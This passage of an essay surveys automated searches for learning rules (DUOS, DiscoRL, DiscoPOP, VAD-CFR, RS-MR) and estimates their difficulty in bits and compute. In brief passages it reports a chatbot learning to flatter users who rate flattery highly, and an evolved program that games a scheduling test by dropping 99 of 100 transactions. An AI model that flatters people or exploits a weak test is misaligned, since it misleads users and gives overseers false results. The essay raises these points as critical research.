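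Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, searched for a new rule for such games. Their main example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Players who pursue their own advantage often end up defecting all the time, which is worse for both than cooperating. A clever learner can avoid this by making cooperation more rewarding for its opponent.

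The discovered rule, DUOS, controls a policy made up of only five probabilities, those of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible combinations of moves. After every match, it updates them using the agent's own record, which includes the opponent's moves. To keep the meta-gradient from exploding, Lee and colleagues used a method close to evolution strategies, but added the random noise to the rule's outputs instead of its weights.

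Across several simple games, DUOS had the best average score in a tournament against human-designed methods, some of which could see their opponents' policies. It also came first when playing against copies of itself, partly because of how the search was designed. In games between copies, the outer loop credited each player with the average of both scores, which directly rewarded cooperation.

### How far can such a search go?

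In a *Nature* commentary on DiscoRL, Joel Lehman, of Lila Sciences and the University of Oxford, sees the main conceptual advance in the search space, the new way the meta-network expresses the core of a reinforcement learning algorithm. The space is wide enough to contain new and better algorithms, yet restricted and smooth enough to search. The drawback, according to Lehman, is that it excludes radically different ideas of reinforcement learning, and people would need new insights to include them.

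The history of these searches supports him. In both LPG and DiscoRL, people supplied the idea of targets for predictions that have no preset meaning. When Lee and colleagues wanted a rule for games against other learners, they had to redesign the rule's inputs, what it changes and how the outer loop assigns credit.

Lehman's other main objection is to the meta-gradient, which improves one rule through a sequence of small steps, each justified by measured results. He thinks this is unlikely to produce innovation without limit. Small steps were enough to take DiscoRL from random targets to the best score on Atari. But a gradient follows only the slope at the current rule, so it can't pursue a different idea that does worse at first. The population in the Lion search, by contrast, could keep statements that did nothing until a later mutation made them useful. It is hard to judge how much this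 matters in practice, partly because, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, researchers had hardly compared the different methods of meta-learning.

Searches of this kind don't solve the problem of specifying the reward. DiscoRL looks for better ways to maximize a given reward, such as the score in a video game, but for many real tasks nobody knows how to write down a reward that captures what people want. Lehman's example is a chatbot that learns to flatter its users because they rate flattery highly; a better learning rule would only make it learn this sooner.

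## What changes when a language model proposes the candidates?

The searches that produced Lion and the AutoML-Zero programs changed their candidates at random, and most of the changes were useless. A language model can make the changes instead. Its training text includes many descriptions of gradient descent and Adam in papers, textbooks and code libraries, so its edits usually make sense. The search then needs far fewer candidates, but it is hard to separate what the search discovered from what the model had already learned in training.

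### How the loop works

The system keeps a collection of programs with their scores. In each round, it picks a program that has scored well and puts its source code into a prompt, often with other programs, their scores and a short description of the task. The language model writes a new version, which the system runs on the proxy tasks. If the new version crashes, the system discards it; otherwise, the system adds it to the collection with its score. The model's weights stay fixed during the search, so the model can build on earlier attempts only because the prompt contains them.

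A language model can rewrite a whole function in one edit. A change that would otherwise take several mutations, such as turning AdamW into Lion, can therefore happen in one round.

The method became widely known through two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. FunSearch (2024) evolved short programs for mathematical problems, such as constructing large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set that made the system famous. AlphaEvolve (2025) edits whole codebases, using a fast language model to produce many candidates and a stronger one for harder edits. It sped up one component of the code that trains Google's Gemini models by 23%. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that the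 early systems drew on the order of a million samples from their language models, while later ones need only hundreds.

### A loss function for preference training

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method designed by people, compares the model with a frozen copy from before this training. For each pair it computes

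$$z = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_0(\text{preferred})} - \ln\frac{\pi(\text{other})}{\pi_0(\text{other})}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the copy's probability and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start $z$ is zero, and it grows as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. DPO minimizes $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, which falls steadily as $z$ rises.

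In 2024, a group that included Lu, from the work on drift functions, had a language model propose other functions of $z$. The group trained a model with each proposal and reported the score back in the next prompt. The best result, DiscoPOP, mixes DPO's loss with an exponential one:

$$L = (1-w)\,\ln(1+e^{-z}) + w\,e^{-z}, \qquad w = \text{sigmoid}(z/0.05)$$

The formula behaves like DPO when $z$ is clearly negative, because $w$ is then close to 0, and the exponential term dominates when $z$ is clearly positive. The group reported that DiscoPOP compared well with existing losses and worked on tasks outside the search.

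The formula is easy to read, but the loss behaves oddly near $z = 0$. It rises from 0.79 at $z = -0.1$ to 0.85 at $z = 0$ and 0.88 at $z = 0.07$ before it begins to fall. At the start of training, when $z = 0$, a small step that lowers the loss therefore moves the model away from the preferred answer. Someone deriving a loss from theory would probably have removed this bump, but the search judged the formula by the trained models' scores, which were good.

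### Language models compared with other ways of searching

Goldie and colleagues made the comparison that they had found missing in reinforcement learning. They searched for several parts of a learning agent, meta-training a neural network for each part, mostly with evolution strategies. They also distilled each trained network by training a second network to imitate it or fitting a formula to its outputs. Separately, they used the DiscoPOP system, in which OpenAI's language model o3-mini wrote candidates in code, starting from an algorithm designed by people.

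The study left out random mutation of programs, the method that found Lion, because each candidate would have needed a compute-heavy simulation and programs with different structures are hard to run side by side on one chip. The study therefore can't show how much better a language model's edits are than random ones.

The searches used either a simulated four-legged robot or four small games in the style of Atari. Goldie and colleagues then tested the results on up to ten environments. The language model's success depended heavily on the part it had to supply:

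| Part of the agent | Result of the language model's proposals |
|---|---|
| drift function | worst on the search tasks, best on new ones |
| optimizer that receives the parameter, its gradient and six running averages | best on both |
| OPEN, an optimizer that also receives such things as a measure of inactive neurons | failed |
| OPEN with a memory | better than the trained network on new tasks, but almost identical to Adam |
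| LPG's update rule | not tried, for lack of a known algorithm to start from |

The language model's proposals took little compute. Systems that use one typically test tens of algorithms, compared with up to 30,000 in one run of the Lion search. Distillation needed no further simulation, because the researchers fed the trained network artificial inputs and recorded its outputs. Copying a network into another of the same size sometimes improved results on new tasks.

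Distilling into formulas worked less well. The formulas contained many unexplained constants, and the method failed when there were many inputs. One distilled version of OPEN moves every parameter by a small constant plus random noise and makes almost no use of the gradient.

The language model's programs came with names and comments, and people can check them. One of its drift functions works with $x = \ln(\rho)/0.2$, where $\rho$ is again an action's new probability divided by its old one. For an action with a positive advantage $A$, the penalty is

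$$A\left(\frac{x^2}{2} - \ln\!\Big(1+\frac{x^2}{2}\Big)\right)$$

If the agent maximizes $\rho A$ minus this penalty, the best value of $\rho$ is about 1.19. PPO, the algorithm the search started from, stops rewarding increases in $\rho$ at 1.2. The program is a smoother version of PPO, which probably explains why it transferred well. But for actions that turned out worse than expected, the program sets the penalty to zero, so unlike PPO, it does not restrain decreases in $\rho$.

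As Goldie and colleagues acknowledge, the language model also had an advantage in the optimizer tests. They tuned the learning rate of its programs for each environment, including the new ones, while the neural networks set their own step sizes. They also ran each discovery only once, so another run could change the ranking.

### AlphaEvolve and games with hidden cards

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and a good strategy has to mix its actions at random. The standard algorithms for finding such strategies belong to a family called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). A program plays against itself and adjusts its strategy after each pass through the game. At every decision point, it keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then plays each action in proportion to its total regret,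 counting negative totals as zero. If the totals are 3, 1 and –2, it plays the three actions 75%, 25% and 0% of the time. The strategy may keep changing from pass to pass without settling down, so the algorithm returns an average over the passes.

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite three parts of this procedure: how regrets accumulate, how they become a strategy, and how much each pass counts in the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the changes, starting from CFR+, a popular variant that resets negative regret totals to zero and gives later passes more weight.

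The score was exploitability, the average amount that a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. Each candidate had an exact score on each of four small games, including two versions of poker and one of liar's dice, and a fifth score for the average. In every round, AlphaEvolve chose one of the five scores at random and favoured parents that did well on it, so a program that was good at only one game could still be chosen as a parent.

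The search produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR. Li and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with seven algorithms designed by people on 18 games, 14 of which the search had not used. VAD-CFR was among the best three on every game and had the lowest exploitability on 15.

They then removed its features one at a time. They report the results as differences of logarithms, which the following table converts into factors. A factor of 10 means that exploitability became ten times worse without the feature:

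| What they removed | Games used in the search | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| a delay of 500 passes before averaging begins | 180,000 | 101 |
| separate discounting of positive and negative regrets | 15,600 | 12 |
| a prediction of the next regrets | 10.7 million | 8 |
| a boost to some regrets | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| tracking of how much the regrets fluctuate | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| everything except the delay, discounting and prediction | 6.3 | 0.76 |

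Tracking volatility, the V in VAD-CFR, reduces exploitability sevenfold on the search games but barely changes it on the others. WOP-CFR, the stripped-down version in the last row, is worse on the search games and about a quarter less exploitable on the rest. This is meta-overfitting in readable code, and people had to find and remove the excess, as they did with Lion's raw program. Li and colleagues also had to simplify their results when they evolved PSRO, another family of algorithms for games, which builds up a population of strategies.

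The most important feature, a delay of 500 passes before averaging begins, may also fit the test too closely. The delay is exactly half of the 1,000 passes after which the team compared the algorithms. It keeps poor early strategies out of the average, but a run that stopped after 400 passes would have nothing to average. The results show that the rule works on new games, but not how well it works with other training lengths.

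The discounting may be close to what people already used, although Li and colleagues call it "extreme". The usual formula multiplies negative regrets at pass $t$ by $t^b/(t^b+1)$, commonly with $b = 0$, which gives a constant factor of 0.5. The search produced $b = -0.1$. If the evolved program uses the same formula, its factor starts at 0.5 and falls only to 0.33 after 1,000 passes.

### OPTScientist and a variant of Muon

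In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhongguancun Academy searched for optimizers for training language models. Language models wrote the candidates in a small special-purpose language instead of Python. Every quantity in this language has a type, such as a single number or a matrix, and a compiler rejects programs that apply a matrix operation to anything other than a matrix. As in the Lion search, this catches many faulty programs before training begins.

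The language has far more built-in operations than the one used to find Lion. One of them orthogonalizes a matrix, so the core of Muon takes two lines, one for the momentum and one for the orthogonalized step.

The system divides each round among four roles. A Theorist suggests a mechanism, based on earlier results and failures. A Designer writes several programs that use it, an Engineer compiles and tests them, and a Reviewer scores them for performance, novelty, stability and resource use. If the same failures recur, the Reviewer can request a new operation, which the system adds as a shorthand for existing ones. Good candidates advance through tests on four language models with 50 to 514 million parameters. The researchers then chose the final optimizer by training a larger model with each finalist.

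The winner, RS-MR, begins like Muon with a running average of the gradients. It evens out the sizes of the rows in this matrix and then orthogonalizes it. It then divides the result into blocks and multiplies each block's step by two gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. One gate measures how well momentum and gradient have agreed in that block over recent steps, and the other measures how well the proposed step agrees with the current gradient. When neither comparison shows agreement or disagreement, both gates are 0.5, so the block takes a quarter of its normal step.

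RS-MR also has a damping term, which divides the step by

$$1 + 0.3\,\text{sigmoid}(r/0.1)$$

where $r$ measures the typical size of the squared momentum. Since $r$ can't be negative, the divisor always lies between 1.15 and 1.3. Squared momentum is usually tiny, so in practice the term should be close to a constant 1.15, which is the same as lowering the learning rate by 13%.

The final test trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters for 3,000 steps. The score is bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text, and lower is better:

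| Optimizer | Bits per byte | Optimizer memory |
|---|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.798 | 1,913 MB |
| Muon | 0.803 | 1,906 MB |
| AdamW | 0.898 | 3,812 MB |
| Lion | 0.920 | 1,906 MB |

In all these runs except AdamW's own, AdamW presumably updated the parameters that aren't weight matrices, as it did for RS-MR. RS-MR beat Muon by 0.6% and was ahead at every check during training. Nine other discovered optimizers also beat Muon, so the lead doesn't come from picking the luckiest of several finalists.

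The 0.6% lead over Muon could still come from unequal tuning. Li and colleagues gave all the optimizers the same data, batch size and number of steps, but they describe no separate tuning for the rivals and no repeated runs. AdamW's score is suspiciously poor, because a 12% gap in bits per byte is hard to reconcile with the small speed-up Muon showed over AdamW at a similar model size when Wen and colleagues tuned both. If AdamW's settings were bad here, Muon's may not have been the best either, and better settings could erase such a small lead.

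The test is also limited in scale. The final model was only about twice as large as the largest one in the search, a far smaller increase than in the tests of Lion. It was trained on about three tokens per parameter, a seventh of the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Li and colleagues call for larger models and longer runs before drawing general conclusions. They don't report the number of candidates, so the search effort behind RS-MR can't be compared with Lion's.

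### What a small number of trials proves

If random mutation needs 30,000 candidates to find a good rule and a language model needs 30, this doesn't show that good rules are a thousand times easier to find than people thought, because the model's count also depends on what it learned in training. Suppose a language model has memorized Lion and writes it in one of every 50 attempts. A search with this model will find Lion after about 50 trials, however rare the rule is among all possible programs. Lion's description length relative to this model is less than six bits, since $\log_2 50$ is about 5.6. The rest of the information is in the model's weights and came from published papers and code.

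The programs that Goldie and colleagues print show traces of this reading. A comment in one optimizer describes a step as "Polyak heavy-ball style", after the inventor of momentum. Another program makes its step 5% larger when gradient and momentum agree and 5% smaller when they don't, which is a milder version of PowerSign. The reading would also explain why the model did well with gradients and running averages, which the literature covers thoroughly, but badly with OPEN's unusual inputs, even though the prompt described them. Goldie and colleagues list the coverage of gradient-based optimization in the training text among the likely reasons for the model's success.

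Huang and colleagues measured how the prompt affects the code a language model writes by estimating how much each word of the prompt contributed to each piece of the output. Example programs and their accompanying instructions had the strongest influence. The researchers then put well-known algorithms into the prompt and used about the simplest search possible, which keeps one program and replaces it only when a new version does better. This combination had the best average rank in five of six settings against six other methods, some with much more elaborate searches, so good starting material helped these searches more than a sophisticated way of selecting among candidates. The problems were standard tests for general-purpose optimization methods and did not involve training neural networks, but the algorithms are similar in kind to those that do.

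Hints in the prompt may also affect how well the search does. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examines ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. The system's standard prompt includes expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners and edges. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in three of three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a plain prompt. If the hints had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur one time in five, so the result is only suggestive. The experiment does show how easily a prompt can supply part of the answer to a search that looks automatic.

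### Is the evolutionary part needed?

Removing the loop tests how much it contributes. Gideoni and colleagues asked a language model for many independent solutions to each of nine mathematical problems and kept the best. With a budget of $20 per problem, this resampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A slightly more complex method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, matched or beat it on six. Neither method favours higher-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model.

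How people posed the problem made a larger difference than the search did. On one problem, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

Resampling isn't always enough, however. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, compared it with 12 versions of the loop, all with the same budget. On each of five tasks, several loops did better than resampling, but the winners changed from task to task. The loops also tended to get stuck, because once the prompt was full of similar programs, the language model wrote more of the same. Forcing it to be more varied didn't reliably help. Runs with good early candidates usually ended well, so Sakarvadia and colleagues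 used part of the budget for independent samples and started the loop from the best of them. This improved three established systems by 2% to 21%.

Many published comparisons rest on a single run of each method. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three such search methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud providers, the method that ranked last on one run ranked first when each was scored by the best of its 40 runs. The most useful number of proposals per run also varied, and for some methods most of the 200 were wasted.

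The extra runs also exposed a fault in one of the tests. The task was to schedule 100 database transactions to finish quickly. One program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling a single transaction and dropping the other 99. The test checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones. People noticed because the trick was crude, but a learning rule that exploits a weakness in its proxy task can be much harder to recognise, as the hidden excess in VAD-CFR suggests.

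None of these experiments involved searching for learning algorithms, so they can't show how much the loop contributed to DiscoPOP or RS-MR. But they are a reason to run a comparison that is still missing, using the same language model, prompt and budget without selection.

There is also evidence that the models do more than recall known answers. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in the same loop on eight tasks, such as planning routes and fitting equations. Models that gave better answers without any search generally finished higher, but some that started with similar scores finished with very different ones. The successful models made frequent small improvements to good solutions, while the others kept proposing new and unrelated ones. How often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of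 the variation in final results as its initial skill did. That is partly true by definition, since a run with many improvements is likely to end with a good score. Still, feedback would have made little difference if the models had only been reciting known answers.

### People read the literature too

One could reply that human researchers also build on earlier papers, as they did with AdamW and Muon. People don't think less of those optimizers for it, so it seems unfair to hold a language model to a stricter standard.

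This reply convincingly defends the results. If WOP-CFR works better on new games than earlier algorithms, it is a useful discovery whatever the language model had read. But the reply doesn't justify inferring from the small number of trials that discovery is easy, because people's quick successes also depend on decades of earlier work.

A cleaner experiment would use a language model trained only on text from before a rule's publication. Gideoni and colleagues similarly point out that their Gemini models can't have copied AlphaEvolve's results, because the models' training data ended in January 2025, months before those results appeared. For Lion, the text would have to end before February 2023. Such a model could not copy the finished rule, but its training text would still include AdamW, momentum and Signum, which together contain nearly all of Lion's parts.

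## How hard are short learning rules to find, once the help is counted?

If a random search needs millions of attempts to find a rule and a language model needs thirty, the difference comes mostly from the help each received. Part of that help can be measured in bits. If one in $N$ random candidates is good enough, blind sampling needs about $N$ attempts on average, and the difficulty is $\log_2 N$ bits.

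| Search space and standard | Share of random candidates | Bits (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's formula, any version of the delta rule | 1 in 1.5 million | 20.5 |
| AutoML-Zero, linear regression | 1 in $10^7$ | 23 |
| AutoML-Zero, rarest case measured | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 40 |
| Lion's search space, as good as AdamW | below 1.5 in a million | more than 19 |

The last row is only a limit, because Chen and colleagues tested two million random programs and found none that were acceptable. If the share of acceptable programs is $d$, the chance of finding none in two million is about $e^{-2{,}000{,}000\,d}$, which falls to 5% when $d$ is 1.5 in a million.

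The two AutoML-Zero figures are too low for the search space of the main experiments, because Real and colleagues measured them with only the necessary operations. For linear regression, the Learn function needs four instructions, each with a different operation. Choosing each operation from the 58 in the main experiments instead of from these four adds $\log_2(58/4)$, or about 3.9 bits, per instruction. This rough correction adds about 15 bits in all, raising the difficulty from 23 bits to about 39. It ignores the larger memory, which makes solutions rarer, and the possibility of solutions that use other operations, which makes them more common.

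### How many bits does Lion take?

Lion takes seven statements in the language of the search that found it: two interpolations, the sign, two for weight decay and two for the learning rate. Writing them down requires specifying each function, the variables it uses, the variable that stores the result, and the constants. The estimate below assumes 45 functions, ten variables, and five bits per constant, which is enough to choose among 32 values.

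| Part of the description | Number | Bits each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| functions | 7 | 5.5 | 38 |
| variables as inputs | 11 | 3.3 | 37 |
| variables that store results | 7 | 3.3 | 23 |
| constants | 4 | 5 | 20 |

This comes to about 118 bits. Allowing three or eight bits per constant would change the total to 110 or 130. On the same count, the nine statements of AdamW take about 146 bits. (The earlier figure of 110 bits for nine statements left out the constants and the names of the results.)

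The program the search actually produced does nearly the same thing as Lion but is much longer, with 21 statements that take about 310 bits.

### Why length and rarity differ

If only one program behaved like Lion, a random program would have a chance of 1 in $2^{118}$ of being that program. But many programs compute exactly the same function. Lion's seven statements can stand in 81 different orders without any change in the result. Two of them add or multiply a pair of variables, which one can swap. Each interpolation can also run the other way, since $\text{interp}(g, m, 0.9)$ equals $\text{interp}(m, g, 0.1)$. The three temporary variables can have any of the five free names, which gives 60 possibilities, and either of the two memories can hold the running average. Multiplied together, these choices give

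$$81 \times 4 \times 4 \times 60 \times 2 = 155{,}520$$

ways to write the same rule in seven statements. That is worth about 17 bits, so Lion's rarity is closer to 101 bits than to 118.

Statements that have no effect make the rule even more common among random programs. A random program of 12 statements can contain Lion's seven in 792 different sets of positions, which makes the rule easier to find by almost another ten bits if the other five statements do no harm. Some programs also reach the same rule by a less direct route, as the actual search did when it computed the sign.

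The discussion so far covers only programs that do exactly what Lion does. But a search accepts any rule that performs as well as its reference, and nobody knows how many rules would pass. If Lion passes on the proxy task, the difficulty of matching AdamW in this space is between 19 and roughly 100 bits. Blind sampling is hopeless at the upper end, but at the lower end a few million more random programs would probably have included a match.

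### How blind search grows with length

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to search through all programs that shows how much computing time blind search must take. Levin search works in rounds, and in round $k$ it runs every program of length $l \le k$ bits for $2^{k-l}$ steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time. If no program in the language is the beginning of another, round $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps in total.

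Suppose a program of length $l$ solves the problem in $t$ steps, including the time to check the answer. It succeeds in the first round that gives it at least $t$ steps. All the earlier rounds together take less time than this one, so the whole search takes fewer than

$$4 \times 2^{\,l} \times t$$

steps. Running time enters only as a multiplier, but each additional bit of length doubles the limit. The method needs no knowledge of the problem beyond a way to recognise a solution, and no other blind search can do better by more than a constant factor. That constant depends on the language and can be enormous.

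For learning rules, $t$ includes the training run that tests the rule. By Chen and colleagues' formula, each additional statement multiplies the number of possible programs by about 4,500, assuming 45 functions, ten variables and two inputs per statement. At 20 minutes per test, testing every one-statement program would take about 60 chip-days. Testing every two-statement program would take 770 chip-years, and testing every three-statement program would take 3.5 million chip-years, whereas Lion has seven statements.

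The same reasoning shows how far a given compute budget can take a blind search. The Lion search's 3,000 chip-days are enough for 216,000 tests of 20 minutes each, or about $2^{18}$. An AutoML-Zero experiment covers a trillion programs, or about $2^{40}$. Testing on tiny tasks thus gave Real and colleagues about 22 more bits of blind search. A test that was easy to run and still predicted performance on large models would therefore be very useful.

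Levin search also assumes that a program either solves the problem or doesn't, whereas learning rules have graded and noisy scores. Noise makes good rules harder to recognise, but graded scores let a search build on partial successes, which no blind search can do.

### What the searches cost

The table gives the reported effort for five searches and converts it to hours. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the searches had different goals and because a CPU core, a TPU core, a TPU chip and a GPU do very different amounts of work in an hour.

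| Search | Reported effort | In hours (arithmetic) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | 10,000 CPU cores for 5 days | 1.2 million core-hours | one of 20 main experiments |
| Lion | about 3,000 TPU v2 days | 72,000 chip-hours | two rounds of searches |
| VeLO | about 4,000 TPU-months | 2.9 million chip-hours | one full-size meta-training run |
| Disco57 | 1,024 TPU v3 cores for 64 hours | 65,536 core-hours | one discovery run |
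| Celo2 | 4.5 hours on one GPU | 4.5 GPU-hours | the final meta-training run |

All 20 AutoML-Zero experiments used a total of 24 million core-hours, or about 2,700 years on a single core. Each Lion search used 100 chips for about three days, so 3,000 TPU days are enough for ten searches. Ten searches generate two to three million programs. The random sample was roughly that large and contained nothing that matched AdamW, yet the search method produced Lion.

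VeLO's figure needs the most caution. Moudgil and colleagues put its compute at about ten times that of GPT-3. But Metz and colleagues report that the chips used less than 10% of their matrix-multiplication capacity, because the training runs consisted of many small calculations. If the comparison with GPT-3 is based on the chips' full capacity, the computation they actually did was at most about equal to GPT-3's. Most of the chips were also idle inference hardware in Google data centres, so using them probably cost the company less than the total suggests. The total also looks slightly high, since running at most 4,000 chips for four weeks comes to no more than about 3,700 TPU-months.

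*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the best Disco57 rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary experiments on each Atari game. A human researcher could easily run that many experiments while developing an algorithm by hand, but three experiments on each of 57 games still require a computing cluster.

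### What people supplied

The compute in the table paid for finding whatever people had left open, and that varied a great deal:

| Search | Gradients | Starting point | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | had to be discovered | empty programs | matrix operations, the Setup–Predict–Learn loop, repairs to the evolved code |
| Lion | supplied | AdamW | functions modelled on existing optimizers, choice of the winner, simplification |
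| VeLO | supplied | untrained network | running averages, a task generator, adjustments during meta-training |
| Disco57 | supplied | untrained network | a value function, a hand-designed optimizer, an older algorithm in the outer loop |
| Celo2 | supplied | untrained network | running averages, orthogonalization, Adam for some parameters, a user to set the step size |

For Lion, the help from the warm start can be estimated. The four mutations that lead from AdamW to Lion's formula add one statement and change three inputs. Specifying the new statement and its position takes about 20 bits, and each changed input takes about nine, for a total of just under 50. Adjusting the learning rate and weight decay might take another 20. Lion is therefore about 70 bits from AdamW, compared with 118 from an empty program. The warm start saved nearly 50 bits, which would shorten a blind search by a factor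 of several hundred trillion.

A blind search of two or three million candidates would still fall far short of covering seventy bits. Selection and other routes must account for the rest. The changes probably did not all have to occur at once, because some intermediate programs scored well enough to survive.

The search that found Lion was given gradients ready-made. In the wider AutoML-Zero language, the Learn function of the evolved backpropagation program would take about 120 bits, close to the 118 bits for Lion itself. That program handles only two layers, while automatic differentiation software gives an optimizer search the gradients of any network. The 118 bits for Lion therefore leave out a large part of the learning algorithm.

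AutoML-Zero provides a rough estimate of how much compute a short list of operations saves. Real and colleagues ran a small version of their search 100 times at each of several scales, allowing only 5 operations in Predict and 9 in Learn. Each run took about 12 hours. With 10 cores, 3 of the 100 runs found something better than a plain neural network, and with 100 cores, 11 did. Dividing the compute by the success rate gives about 4,000 core-hours per success at the smaller scale and 11,000 at the larger. In the main experiments, which allowed 58 operations in each function, 13 of 20 runs succeeded, or 1.8 million core-hours per success. The wider search thus took 170 to 460 times as much compute per success. Part of the difference comes from larger tasks, with up to 256 features instead of 16, and three successes in 100 runs are too few for a reliable rate.

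Metz and colleagues adjusted VeLO's outer loop by hand as it ran. They began with small problems for about 17 days and moved to larger ones when they noticed meta-overfitting. When some test tasks began to diverge, they returned to an earlier version of the optimizer and doubled the batch size. Finally, they raised the limit on training length tenfold because VeLO did badly on long runs. Throughout, they monitored its results on hand-designed tasks, especially the worst tenth. They call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated", and could do only one full-scale run.

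Failed attempts should also be counted, though papers rarely report the resources they took. The VeLO team tried scaling each family of tasks by hand before settling on a simple way to balance tasks with very different losses, but the hand scaling gave worse results. They also trained a neural network to predict how standard optimizers would do on each task, which made the system more complicated without improving it. For AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues tried combining code from two parent programs, but this did not work in preliminary tests.

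Celo2 used the least compute, but it may also have borrowed the most from earlier work. Its 4.5 hours cover only the final run and leave out the comparison of variants, in which some choices mattered a lot. Going back to four units per layer, as in VeLO, raised the loss on the 30-million-parameter language model from 3.81 to 4.13. Restoring an earlier learned optimizer's multiplier for the size of each update raised it from 3.81 to 3.90. The tasks and much of the training recipe came from Celo, and the features came from earlier learned optimizers. Counting only the final run leaves out this earlier work, just as counting only the edit that separates AdamW from Adam would leave out the work behind Adam.

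### Proposing, testing and confirming

A search needs resources to propose a rule, test it on the proxy tasks, and confirm that it works at the scale where people want to use it.

Proposing a rule by mutation takes almost no compute. Proposing one with a language model takes more, but a search needs fewer proposals. For learned optimizers, each proposal is a small change to the weights, and most of the compute goes into working out which change would help.

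Testing used most of the compute in the searches. AutoML-Zero tested a program in 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds on one core, while testing a Lion candidate took up to 20 minutes on a TPU chip. VeLO averaged the results of tens of thousands of complete training runs to make a single weight update. Short tests allow a search to try more rules but provide less information about each one.

Confirming a rule can take more compute than finding it. Two days on the 512 chips that trained Lion's largest target models is 1,024 chip-days, a third as many as the entire search used, and those chips were two generations newer than the ones used in the search. A fair comparison also requires a run with the rival optimizer, and several more to tune both.

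The tests to confirm VeLO began with small models, but tuning the NAdamW baseline alone took 83,000 training runs of up to an hour each (1,000 settings on each of 83 tasks). These runs may have used as many chip-hours as the whole search for Lion.

Rezk and colleagues explain why confirmation matters so much for a rule that took a lot of compute to find. People justify that compute by saying that faster training will later make up for it, but savings on the meta-training tasks don't count because the search has already solved those. Suppose VeLO cut the compute for every new run by a tenth. People would have to use it on work that otherwise takes 40,000 TPU-months before they recovered the 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training. At the same rate of saving, they would recover the compute for Celo2's final run after 45 GPU-hours of such work.

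Nearly all the compute used for Celo2 went to confirming that it worked. Moudgil and colleagues ran their large tests on 32 TPU v4 chips and usually tried seven learning rates per optimizer. One hour on those chips is 32 chip-hours, seven times as many as the final meta-training run took.

The compute needed for large tests limits what a search can discover. A rule that helps only very large models will look ordinary on a small proxy task, so the search will discard it before any larger test. Trying more candidates wouldn't help, and neither would funnel selection, because it starts from the candidates that did well on the small tasks.

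### Are short rules easy to find?

One could argue that useful learning rules are easy to find. They are short, and several searches have found such rules on limited budgets without being given the answer. If so, they can't be very rare, and a process with enough trials should be able to find them without a designer.

Many useful rules are short, but the evidence is biased toward short rules because people tend to invent rules they can write down and understand. Chen and colleagues also preferred simple programs, partly because they expected them to generalize better. There may be good rules thousands of bits long that nobody has noticed. And Lion is short only in a language that includes interpolation and leaves computing the gradients to other code.

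The budgets were also limited by the standards of large technology companies. On the project page for DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in the future. But the published budgets come from searches that worked, and failed searches are much less likely to be published. If ten other teams spent as much and found nothing, the total budget per discovery is about eleven times the published figure.

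The weakest step in the argument is the claim that nobody gave the searches the answer. Designers didn't supply the full answer, but they removed most of the difficulty beforehand. For Lion, they supplied the gradients and a starting program worth nearly 50 bits. For Celo2, they supplied almost everything in Muon. Success under these conditions shows that good rules are common near AdamW or Muon, which is a much weaker claim than that they are common among all short programs.

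AutoML-Zero is the best reply to this objection, because Real and colleagues removed the gradients, the model and the starting program. After automatic clean-up, their best program has 17 instructions. Specifying the operations takes about 100 bits and the memory addresses another 130, or 230 bits in total without the constants. Equivalent programs make the target less rare, as they do for Lion, but hardly bring it down to the 40 bits that a trillion blind guesses can cover. Evolution must have gained most of the remaining bits by building on partial solutions. It also handled the longer list of operations with a few hundred times as much computation, whereas a blind search would need 44,000 times as much for the extra choices in just the four Learn instructions for linear regression.

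So the designers' help doesn't explain everything, though AutoML-Zero kept some important parts of it, such as operations that suit neural networks and tasks that reward even slight learning.

On this evidence, a search can find learning rules of one or two hundred bits if partial solutions score better than nothing and each test takes less than a millisecond. But every search described here that produced an optimizer for large models was given gradients, along with either running averages or a ready-made function for computing running averages, so the amount of searching it needed reflects only the last part of the discovery.

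## How far does the comparison with biological evolution hold?

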